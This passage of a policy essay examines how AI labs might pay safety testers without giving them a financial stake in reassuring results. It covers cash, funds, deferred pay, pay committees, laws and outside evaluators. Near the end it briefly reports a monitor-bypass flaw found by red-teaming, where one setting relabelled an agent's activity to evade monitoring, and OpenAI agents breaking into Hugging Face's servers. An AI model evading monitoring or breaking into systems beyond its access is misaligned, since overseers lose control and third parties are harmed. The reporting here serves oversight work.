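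Testers paid in cash instead of shares could still gain or lose with the share price in two ways. If the lab resets the cash every year to match the value of colleagues' shares, a 5% fall in the share price this year could cut a tester's cash next year by $30,000. Fixing the amount for three or four years would prevent most of this. Testers at a listed lab could also use the cash to buy its shares, so the lab would have to forbid that, preferably for their households too.

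Testers who take cash also give up any gains if the company's shares rise. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $965 billion in three years, according to Dong (2026), *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information. Each share gained less than that, because some of the increase was new money from investors. Shares can also lose value. Employees of the chip company Cerebras who kept their shares after its listing saw them fall sharply within six months, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

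A lab that pays testers in cash instead of shares cannot compensate them later for missed share growth without bringing back the conflict of interest. If it promises them a bonus whenever the shares double, they again have a reason to want good news. The lab can instead offer a fixed premium in advance, such as $720,000 in cash in place of $600,000 in shares. Some people who expect the shares to double will still refuse, and the lab may lose them as testers.

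### A fund instead of company shares

A diversified fund offers some growth that isn't tied to one company. The lab would put the $600,000 into a fund that invests in the whole stock market. If the lab makes up 1.5% of the fund, a 5% fall in the lab's value costs the tester $450.

The tester's loss could be larger, because bad news about one lab's model may also lower the share prices of chip makers and cloud companies. If these companies make up 30% of the fund and fall by 1%, the tester loses another $1,800. A fund that leaves out AI developers and their main suppliers would avoid most of these losses.

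The lab should exchange a tester's shares for fund units at the time of the grant. If it grants the shares in January and waits until they vest in December to exchange them, the tester's pay depends on the lab's share price for eleven months.

A fund of rival AI companies might appeal to testers who want to profit from the AI boom, but it would create a new bias. If customers go to rivals when the lab delays a launch, testers who hold the fund gain from the delay.

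### Deferred cash that the lab can cut

A tester paid in guaranteed cash loses nothing by testing carelessly, unless the lab notices and fires them. The lab could therefore pay $360,000 of the $600,000 during the year, defer the other $240,000 for four years, and cut the deferred part if the tester concealed results or was negligent.

An accident alone should not be enough to justify cutting a tester's pay. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who has the authority to stop a frontier AI system, propose reviewing how people made a decision rather than how it turned out. A reviewer would ask whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left critics alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule leads surgeons to refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates down. A tester who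 lost money after every accident could similarly protect their pay by calling every model dangerous.

Under such a rule, the lab could cut the award of a tester who deleted failed runs, reported tests they had not done, or left out an alarming result. It could not cut an award on the grounds that a finding delayed a launch, that later tests contradicted an honest warning, or that a model caused harm after careful testing.

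Suppose a second team re-checks 20% of reports and detects concealment three times out of four. A tester who hides a result then has a 15% chance of losing $240,000, an expected loss of $36,000. This is more than the $30,000 that a tester with one year's shares would save by preventing a 5% fall in their value, but much less than the $150,000 that a tester who already holds $3 million in shares would save.

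Managers could also abuse the rule by looking for mistakes in reports whose conclusions they dislike, since almost any long test report contains some. The lab should therefore randomly choose which reports to check, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, and let people who do not answer to the product teams decide any pay cut.

### What the change would cost

The table shows one year's pay under each design, assuming the tester has received the whole year's award and sold none of it when the lab's value falls by 5%. A 5% rise would produce gains of the same size.

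| Form of the $600,000 award | Cash paid during the year, including salary | Rest of the package | Effect of a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company shares | $300,000 | $600,000 in shares | −$30,000 |
| Cash fixed at grant | $900,000 | None | $0 |
| Diversified fund | $300,000 | $600,000 in the fund | −$450 |
| Partly deferred cash | $660,000 | $240,000 in deferred cash | $0 |

The zero for deferred cash assumes that the lab stays in business. If the lab went bankrupt, the tester would have to claim the deferred money along with the lab's other creditors.

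Any of the three alternatives would cost the lab $600,000 a year per tester, or $30 million a year for 50 testers. In the 2024 discussion, the commenter who estimated typical pay calculated that replacing the equity of a thousand employees would cost an extra $600 million a year in cash. That is the same cost per person, but for twenty times as many people. Another commenter replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations.

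Anthropic could easily pay $30 million. It had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and at its third-quarter revenue rate it takes in $30 million about every four hours. A lab with less cash could sell shares to investors instead of giving them to testers. Raising $30 million at Anthropic's listing price would take about 361,000 shares, less than 0.003% of the 13.4 billion that MarketWatch counted. At OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock per employee, the cost for 50 testers would be $75 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* put OpenAI's total stock pay at around $6 billion a year.

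Even the $30 million overstates the extra cost, because the lab no longer gives these testers $30 million in shares. The extra cost is any premium the lab pays them for giving up the shares' potential growth. A 20% premium would be $6 million a year.

### Who would set the pay?

Paying in cash does not protect a tester whose manager decides how much they get. A lab could set up a separate pool for testers and have directors who hold no equity in the company divide it. The pool might be $30 million a year, fixed for three years whatever the lab earns. The head of testing would propose each award and give reasons, the directors would approve or change it, and the heads of product and research would have no say. The pool would have to pay in cash or fund units, because awards in shares would still tie testers' wealth to the company's value.

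The Financial Stability Forum recommended in 2009 that chief executives and their teams should not have primary control of a bank's pay system. It also recommended that the directors most closely involved know enough about measuring risk to settle disputes over it. At a lab, those directors would need to understand a disputed biological weapons test well enough to judge whether the tester is right or just stubborn.

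At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, could form a pay committee for testers, although the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

A chief executive who had no control over the pool might still shrink the testing team or refuse to fill its vacancies, so the directors would also need to control the team's budget and staffing. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts.

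Internal auditors could look for interference in testers' pay by checking each year whether those who reported unwelcome results received lower awards. With only 50 testers, they would have to read individual cases, because averages would be weak evidence. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe an audit department that would report directly to a lab's board. They expect audits of decision rights and escalation to be cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models themselves. The auditors would also need to be paid without company shares.

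### Shares that testers already own

Suppose the tester on this package already has $3 million in shares. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost them $180,000 in total, and would still cost them $150,000 if the lab paid new awards in cash. Fifty such testers would hold $150 million in shares. If each instead held the company-wide average that EconoTimes calculated for Anthropic, the total would be about $2.2 billion.

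The lab does not have to provide this money itself, because testers can sell vested shares to other investors. At Anthropic, the lock-up will slow these sales, since MarketWatch expects it to release shares in batches, roughly every two weeks after each earnings report.

A lab could require testers to sell on dates fixed in advance. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had considered imposing preset trading plans on all its employees to avoid concerns about insider trading. This would be unusual. Dong cites a law firm's finding that only 13% of the large American companies in the S&P 100 require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through such plans. Employees would lose the flexibility to trade when they like, as Liz Walsh, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, pointed out, but for testers that would be useful.

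The schedule should consist of many small sales. Suppose a test result would lower the share price by 5%. A tester who sells all $3 million of their shares on 1 March saves $150,000 by holding the result back until 2 March. If they instead sell $250,000 a month for a year, holding it back past one sale saves $12,500. After six months they still have $1.5 million in shares, so a 5% fall costs them $75,000. The lab should also stop testers from cancelling the plan, since a tester who expects good news would otherwise be tempted to keep the shares.

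Hedging could remove a tester's exposure to the share price sooner. The tester could agree to pay an investment bank any gain on the shares, and the bank would cover any loss. Banks forbid their own staff from hedging so that the staff share in later losses, but a lab wants its testers to be indifferent to the share price.

A tester who hedges more stock than they own profits from bad news. For example, a tester with $3 million in shares and a hedge on $5 million would gain $100,000 if the share price fell 5%. The lab would therefore have to approve the size of each hedge, and the tester would have to arrange it before learning any important unpublished results. Lock-up agreements commonly prohibit hedging as well as selling.

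Testers cannot sell unvested shares, but the lab can replace those shares with a promise of cash. It could value them at the average share price over the previous 30 days and pay that amount on the original vesting dates. If half of each tester's $3 million in shares is unvested, this would cost $75 million for 50 testers, spread over the remaining vesting period.

Taxes make it more complicated to deal with old shares than to change new pay. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for the company's staff, notes that options, restricted stock units and shares can have very different tax consequences. In the United States, stock units generally count as ordinary income when the employee receives the shares, much as cash would, so replacing future units with cash changes a tester's tax bill little.

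Selling old shares can lead to a large tax bill. An early employee who bought shares for almost nothing would have a taxable gain of nearly $3 million. At an assumed rate of 35%, the tax would be about $1 million in the year of the sale. The employee might have preferred to pay it many years later, or to give the shares to charity and avoid most of it. US government officials who have to sell shares because of a conflict of interest can apply to postpone the tax if they reinvest in permitted funds or government bonds. A lab's employees can't do this, so the lab might have to help with the bill or let them sell over several tax years.

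### Rewards for flaws and forecasts

A lab could also pay testers extra for good work, for example with a bounty for every flaw they find. That would discourage them from overlooking problems, but it would give them a reason to exaggerate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators avoid developer payments that depend on an assessment's outcome. A bounty is such a payment, even though it rewards finding problems.

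*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why strong rewards can backfire in jobs with several tasks. It discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

In a simple version of their model, an employee's pay is β + αx. Here β is a fixed wage, x is a measured result and α is the reward for each unit of it. The best contract makes the following sum as large as possible:

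B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

B(t) is the employer's benefit from how the employee divides their effort t among tasks, and C(t) is what that effort costs the employee. The last term is the cost of making pay depend on luck. It grows with the employee's dislike of risk, r, and the amount of chance in the measured result, σ², and it quadruples when the bounty doubles.

The greater danger for a lab is that a bounty changes how testers divide their time. Suppose a tester spends half the week on standard attacks, finding a flaw every five hours, and the other half investigating why a model behaved strangely in one test. The investigation may lead nowhere, or it may reveal the model's most dangerous fault. If the lab pays $2,000 per flaw, the tester earns $400 an hour on average from standard attacks and may earn nothing from the investigation. The tester then has a reason to drop the investigation, and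 also to report five slight variations of one flaw as separate flaws.

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract when some of an employee's tasks are hard to measure, even if others can be measured well and the employee responds strongly to money. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding performance on another that competes with it for the employee's time. The result assumes that people on a fixed wage still do some work willingly, which seems reasonable for safety testers.

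They also pointed out that an employer can encourage a task by removing rewards for competing tasks. If shares reward a tester for reassuring conclusions, taking the shares away makes honest work relatively more attractive, and the lab doesn't have to measure honesty. In their model, it is also better to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A lab could pay bounties to people who only run standard attacks and fixed salaries to those who interpret the results.

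Paying testers for accurate forecasts avoids the bias towards bad news. A tester might estimate the chance that outside researchers will get past a model's safeguards within 90 days of release. The lab could pay $100,000 × (1 − (p − y)²), where p is the tester's estimate and y is 1 if the researchers succeed and 0 if they don't. Testers earn the most on average by reporting the probability they actually believe.

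The formula gives only a weak reason to be honest. A tester who believes the chance is 12% but writes 8% loses an average of $160, which is 0.04², or 0.0016, of the maximum reward. To offset a $30,000 loss on shares, the maximum reward would have to be $18.75 million. Forecast rewards cannot cancel out the influence of equity, although they could help a lab notice testers who are often badly wrong. They also work only for events that happen fairly soon. If the lab cancels a release because of a forecast, nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

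A commenter under Scholl's post suggested paying evaluators nothing until they could prove they had been right, and then giving them a huge prize. Someone replied that this could exclude capable people without other income, and that evaluators' need for money would give others a way to influence them. For the worst risks, it might also take the disaster itself to prove an evaluator right.

### Equity that pays only if AI goes well

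Another commenter proposed "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that safely brought enormous benefits. Suppose a tester holds a certificate that pays $10 million in 2040 if an independent panel decides that this has happened. The tester would no longer gain from a reassuring report that only lifted the share price for a few months. If a hasty release lowered the chance of a payout from 60% to 59%, the certificate's expected value would fall by $100,000.

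One release will rarely matter that much to the future of the world. If it lowered the chance of a payout by a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be $1,000. Like a junior risk officer with bank shares, the tester would then be making decisions that barely affect the payout. The tester also couldn't use the certificate to pay rent in 2027, and being allowed to sell it would remove the incentive to care about 2040.

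Deciding whether AI has gone well would also be hard. *The Windfall Clause* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2020) develops a related idea, that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The report leaves the exact terms unresolved, even though profits are much easier to measure than benefits to the world.

The payout should not depend on the tester's own lab being the one that succeeds. An online post, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, raises this problem for chief executives who would personally direct how a company's windfall is spent. A tester whose certificate paid only if their own lab won would have a similar reason to keep it ahead of its rivals, and so to oppose delays. Linking the certificate to the whole world's results would avoid this, but each tester would have even less influence over whether it pays.

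### Pay after an unwelcome finding

Under the ordinary terms of an equity award, a tester who reports bad news at the wrong time can lose pay. Under Anthropic's six-month vesting rule, a new tester on this package who reported an alarming result and lost their job after five months would forfeit about $250,000.

OpenAI no longer makes new employees wait six months for their first shares, a wait it had already shortened from a year. According to The Decoder, the company wanted employees to take more risks without worrying that they might lose their jobs before receiving any shares. The same argument applies to a tester who risks angering a manager.

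A lab could go further and protect testers for two years after every report. During that time, managers could not dismiss a tester or cut their pay without approval from the directors who run the testers' pay pool. If the lab dismissed the tester anyway, it would have to pay all deferred and unvested awards at once, unless the directors found concealment or negligence. Under the deferred-cash package, the lab would owe $720,000 to a tester with three years of awards.

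Testers should get this job protection after every report, including reassuring ones. If only alarming reports brought job security, a tester who expected to be laid off could file a weak warning to save their job.

A manager can still punish a tester without changing their pay, by giving them nothing important to do. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor keep the names of people who challenge a decision, so that junior staff can object without being punished. That would work better at a large company than in a team of 50, where colleagues can often guess who wrote a warning.

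### Who counts as a tester?

If the pay rules cover only people with "safety" in their job title, a lab can avoid them by having a tester run the experiment and a product manager write the conclusion. If the rules cover everyone who contributes to a test, they may include hundreds of engineers who build the software or answer one technical question.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that lead outside auditors should own no direct equity in the company they audit, while the rest of the team should disclose what they own. A lab could similarly pay cash instead of equity to anyone who chooses the tests, signs the conclusions or advises on release, and require everyone who helps them to disclose their equity in the lab. The head of testing would then be paid in cash, while an engineer who spends two weeks repairing the testing software would only have to disclose their holdings.

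A lab may need to extend cash pay to more people. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as classing an incident as minor, can make the release almost inevitable. If a lab extended cash pay from 50 people to 200, the yearly cost would rise to $120 million. The largest labs could still afford that, but the change would create many more disputes about who belongs in the group.

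A researcher who moves from a model-building team to the testers may already hold shares in the lab. The lab should convert any unvested shares to cash on the day of the move, at an average of recent prices, and put the vested shares into a sales plan. Until most of the vested shares are sold, the lab could keep the researcher from signing conclusions about its newest model.

A tester who returns to model-building would start receiving shares again. The lab should not compensate them for any rise in the share price while they were testing, because expecting that payment would give them back a stake in the company during their time as a tester. Even without the payment, they might benefit from a temporary fall in the share price just before they return. A $600,000 award buys 6,000 shares at $100 each, but 6,316 if the price has just dropped by 5%. If the lab waited six months after a person's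 last test report before making their first new share award, it would be harder to profit in this way.

These rules would make people less willing to spend a year on the testing team, as a commenter in the 2024 discussion expected. Some labs might prefer to keep a small permanent group of testers on cash pay and have model-builders help them without signing anything.

### Executives who can overrule the testers

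Paying a co-founder in cash from now on would hardly change a $19.9 billion stake, and selling the stake would take years. For executives with stakes this large, a lab would have to restrict their decisions instead of changing their pay.

A lab could require approval from directors without equity for any release that its testers have advised against. A chief executive who wanted to go ahead would have to give written reasons, and the directors would see the testers' original report rather than a summary by management. A lab with no such directors would have to appoint some or give the vote to an outside body.

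Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a first step a lab can take without a new law or an agreement with its rivals. The lab would publish a list of who can stop a release, who can override them, and which body must hear about the override. Any record of an overridden warning would name the person who overrode it. They think the most revealing figure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, because a lab that listens to its testers may seldom need to stop anything formally.

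Executives could get around both arrangements by influencing the testers before they write their report. A chief executive might ask informally what the result will be, then suggest a narrower test or milder wording. To make this harder, testers could choose the tests and the pass mark before they see any results, and store each draft where managers cannot alter it. If an estimate fell from 12% to 8% after a meeting with the chief executive, the directors could then ask the tester why.

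## What do AI laws and evaluator standards say about testers' financial interests?

No AI law or code in force in late 2026 appears to stop a lab from paying its safety testers in shares. The closest is a European code of practice, which lists staff incentives among the signs of a healthy risk culture but lets companies decide the form of pay. Standards for outside evaluators are stricter. Anthropic, for example, believes that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate, which would exclude nearly all of its own staff from evaluating Anthropic.

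### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk.

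The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. One example it gives is "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence" for staff who assess and reduce risks, so that they avoid excessive risks and assess the models without bias. A lab could cite this passage to justify switching its testers to cash, or to justify still paying them in shares, by arguing that a stake in the company's future discourages recklessness.

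The banking directive is much more specific than the code, so a supervisor can read a control officer's bonus formula and see whether the bank has broken the rule. The code lists incentives as only one of several examples of a healthy risk culture, so the AI Office would have to argue that a lab's risk culture as a whole was unhealthy.

The code is closer to banking law on reporting lines. Signatories should make a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for supporting and monitoring the management of severe risks. That executive must not also run research or product development, but can still own a large stake in the whole company.

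### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law does not specify how labs must pay their testers, but if a lab promised in its framework to pay them in cash, breaking that promise might lead to a fine. The deterrent would be small, since Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

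SB 53 protects testers' jobs more than their pay. It covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports.

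A tester who is fired for such a report can therefore sue over the loss of unvested shares, but not over a fall in the share price caused by the report, because nobody has retaliated. The law also protects reports of clear dangers better than reports of uncertain ones. A tester who estimates a 12% risk that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, when a manager would prefer 8%, may find it hard to show that the model poses a specific and substantial danger.

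SB 53 already defines the group of employees that a pay reform would need to cover. A lab that wanted to pay its testers in cash could start from that definition instead of job titles.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office's staff will therefore have colleagues who know how banks pay their control staff, but the act contains no similar pay rule for them to enforce at AI labs.

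Other states have focused on outside checks. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law, according to a provision quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Massachusetts may go further and require independent evaluators to test the most capable models. The state Senate passed such a provision in July 2026, but the House version of the bill has no equivalent. The bill lapses if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

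### What the labs have promised

The labs' own safety frameworks contain little about the finances of the people who test their models. The closest commitment is probably Anthropic's promise, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. That rules out the kind of exit agreement OpenAI used until 2024, but it doesn't change how much an employee loses when the share price falls.

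The frameworks leave companies a good deal of choice even about outside testing. *Embedded Assessments* quotes Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies as providing for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". A lab can follow such a policy and still not invite outside evaluators during a difficult period.

In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the strength of that pledge depends on how "independent" is defined.

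### May an outside evaluator own shares?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the clearest position from a lab, which is that evaluators need both expertise and independence and "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". Anthropic announced at the same time that it had begun giving a team from the research group METR employee-like access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is slightly more permissive than Anthropic's principle, since it bans only lead auditors from holding direct equity. This matters because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked at a lab. Suppose a former Anthropic engineer joins an evaluation team with $200,000 in shares still under lock-up. Anthropic's principle would bar the engineer from evaluating Anthropic until they had sold the shares, but the auditing proposal would let them help with the technical work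 if they disclosed the shares and somebody else led the audit.

A ban on owning shares also does not cover future pay. An evaluator who owns no shares may still hope for a job at the lab. Suppose the job would pay $500,000 more a year for at least two years, and a harsh report lowers the evaluator's chance of getting it by ten percentage points. The expected loss is at least $100,000, the same amount that someone with $2 million in shares would lose if the share price fell 5%.

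The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which evaluators may not take a job at a company they have assessed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such periods both for auditors joining a lab and for lab staff becoming auditors. *Embedded Assessments* suggests that evaluators might also have to wait before joining one of the lab's competitors, and that evaluation organisations could rotate staff between reviews so that they don't become too familiar with one company. However, cooling-off periods make it harder to recruit evaluators, and rotation means that each new evaluator has to learn the lab's systems from the beginning. *Embedded Assessments* therefore relies more on evaluators disclosing conflicts of interest than on excluding everyone with past connections to a lab.

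Evaluators have also begun to set their own standards. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. The Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has since endorsed embedded assessments and outlined what would make them credible.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic is paying at least one of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) states that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

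*Embedded Assessments* recommends avoiding payments that depend on an assessment's outcome. But even with a flat fee, an evaluator's future income can depend on the outcome if the lab decides whether to renew the contract. Suppose a small evaluation company receives $2 million a year from a lab and expects the work to continue for five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by ten percentage points, it reduces the company's expected revenue by $1 million, even though this year's fee is fixed and nobody at the company owns shares in the lab.

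Accenture should be less vulnerable to this pressure because it is much larger and has many other clients. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. A finding that kept a popular model off the market could hurt that business, so Accenture has a commercial interest in seeing models released even if Anthropic never threatens to end the contract.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If developers choose their own evaluators, they can look for lenient ones, and evaluators have a reason to build a reputation for being easy to work with, as the auditors in Gujarat did under the old system. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also proposes a nonprofit body, modelled on the one that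 oversees accounting firms in the United States, to supervise the auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary.

Labs can fund evaluators without making them dependent. The OCC gets most of its income from fees on the banks it supervises, but a bank cannot withhold the fee because it dislikes an examiner's report. A bank's main way to avoid the OCC is to switch from a national to a state charter, which gives it a different supervisor. AI labs could similarly pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and an outside body could assign evaluators and pay them from the fund. Only a handful of organisations are capable of the work, so assignments could not be as random as they were in Gujarat, but no lab could end an evaluator's income on its own.

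### What government examiners may own

Government employees face stricter rules than any of these proposals would impose. A US criminal law, Section 208 of Title 18, forbids federal employees from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their own finances. The ban also applies if the matter would affect the finances of their spouse, their minor child, or an organisation they are negotiating with for a job. A violation can lead to up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful.

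The law applies to staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, because they are federal employees. Assessing one lab's unreleased model would very probably count as a particular matter. An ethics regulation exempts holdings of up to $15,000 in the listed shares of the companies involved. The tester with $3 million in Anthropic shares would have to sell most of them or obtain a waiver before testing Anthropic's models for the government. The exemption does not cover unlisted shares, so even a much smaller holding would have been a problem before Anthropic's listing. Diversified funds are generally exempt.

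In Britain, staff of the AI Security Institute are civil servants, so they must declare shares and other business interests that they or their close family could benefit from through their official position. Their department can then give them different work or tell them to sell the shares. This is more flexible than the American law, but it relies on a manager noticing the problem and acting on it.

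Bank examiners face some of the tightest restrictions on financial interests. The OCC's ethics rules generally forbid its examiners to own shares in any commercial bank, including those they never examine. Senior US examiners must also wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. An equivalent share ban for AI evaluators would cover all the labs. It would also prevent bias against a lab's competitors, because an evaluator with shares in OpenAI could gain from a harsh report on Anthropic.

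| Checker | Shares in the company checked | Source of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer at an EU bank | Allowed, and often part of the bonus | The bank |
| Safety tester at a lab | Allowed, and usual | The lab |
| Outside evaluator at Anthropic | None, under the company's stated principle | Varies; Anthropic pays Accenture |
| US government AI tester | Only small listed holdings, without a waiver | The government |
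| UK government AI tester | Must declare them; the department can order a sale | The government |
| OCC bank examiner | None, in any commercial bank | Mostly fees on all supervised banks |

A bank's own risk officers can hold its shares, and may have to, but outside examiners cannot hold any. AI labs are moving towards the same arrangement, in which employees who hold shares do the testing and outside evaluators who hold none review their work.

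The arrangement is less risky at a bank, partly because the internal checkers usually have less at stake. Outside examiners also have legal powers to inspect the bank and order changes if the internal checkers are lenient, whereas outside evaluators at a lab mostly have only the powers the lab has given them.

### Evaluators as bank supervisors

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to embedded evaluators and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. The evaluators' role is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and their training processes. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

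In November Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace frontier development. A law based on these principles could give evaluators powers that a voluntary agreement cannot, but it would also have to settle who pays them and what they may own. Legislators elsewhere face the same questions. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

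The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not comparable to a bank supervisor, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit.

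The point about authority is hard to dispute, because a national bank cannot dismiss its OCC examiners, while Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it. The point about friendships also matters, because a ban on shares doesn't address them.

SE Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. An evaluator with friends at the company can evidently still find serious technical faults. But it is easier to report a fault that engineers can fix than to tell those friends that their next model should not be released.

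Anthropic also keeps some control over what the public learns. It can require the six METR employees now working in its offices to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). There are good reasons to allow this, since a detailed account of a security flaw could help an attacker. *Embedded Assessments* recommends a narrow right to redact, under which evaluators keep editorial control and state whether the missing passages matter to their conclusions.

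### Why the inside testers still matter

The pay of in-house testers still matters when a lab has outside evaluators, because those evaluators rely on the testers for much of their evidence. Anthropic has six METR evaluators for roughly 5,300 staff, or about one for every 880. Evaluators from Accenture and elsewhere will add to the six, but they cannot repeat every test the company runs.

The investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how limited outsiders' access can be. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at the company after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had planned for two days but agreed to more visits so that the investigators could clarify questions. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to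 AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Longer access would solve some of these problems, but evaluators would still start with what the lab's own staff had recorded. Suppose in-house testers run 200 tests and get ten alarming results, but report only seven and explain away the other three as faults in the test. If the evaluators examine all seven reported results and a random 20% of the other 193, they will find, on average, fewer than one of the three unreported results.

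Evaluators also have to ask employees for opinions. *Embedded Assessments* proposes interviewing a lab's alignment researchers about whether current techniques will remain reliable over the next three, six and twelve months. A pessimistic answer could support delaying the next model, and the researchers probably own shares in the company. Evaluators can check a log against the original data, but they cannot check a twelve-month forecast until the year is over. Paying testers in cash would help most with this kind of evidence.

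Embedded evaluators could also help enforce such a change. Amodei wants them to verify that a lab keeps its safety commitments, and a promise to pay testers in cash would be fairly easy to check. With access to payroll and share records, an evaluator could see whether everyone who signed a test report had a cash contract, and whether any of them had received shares since.
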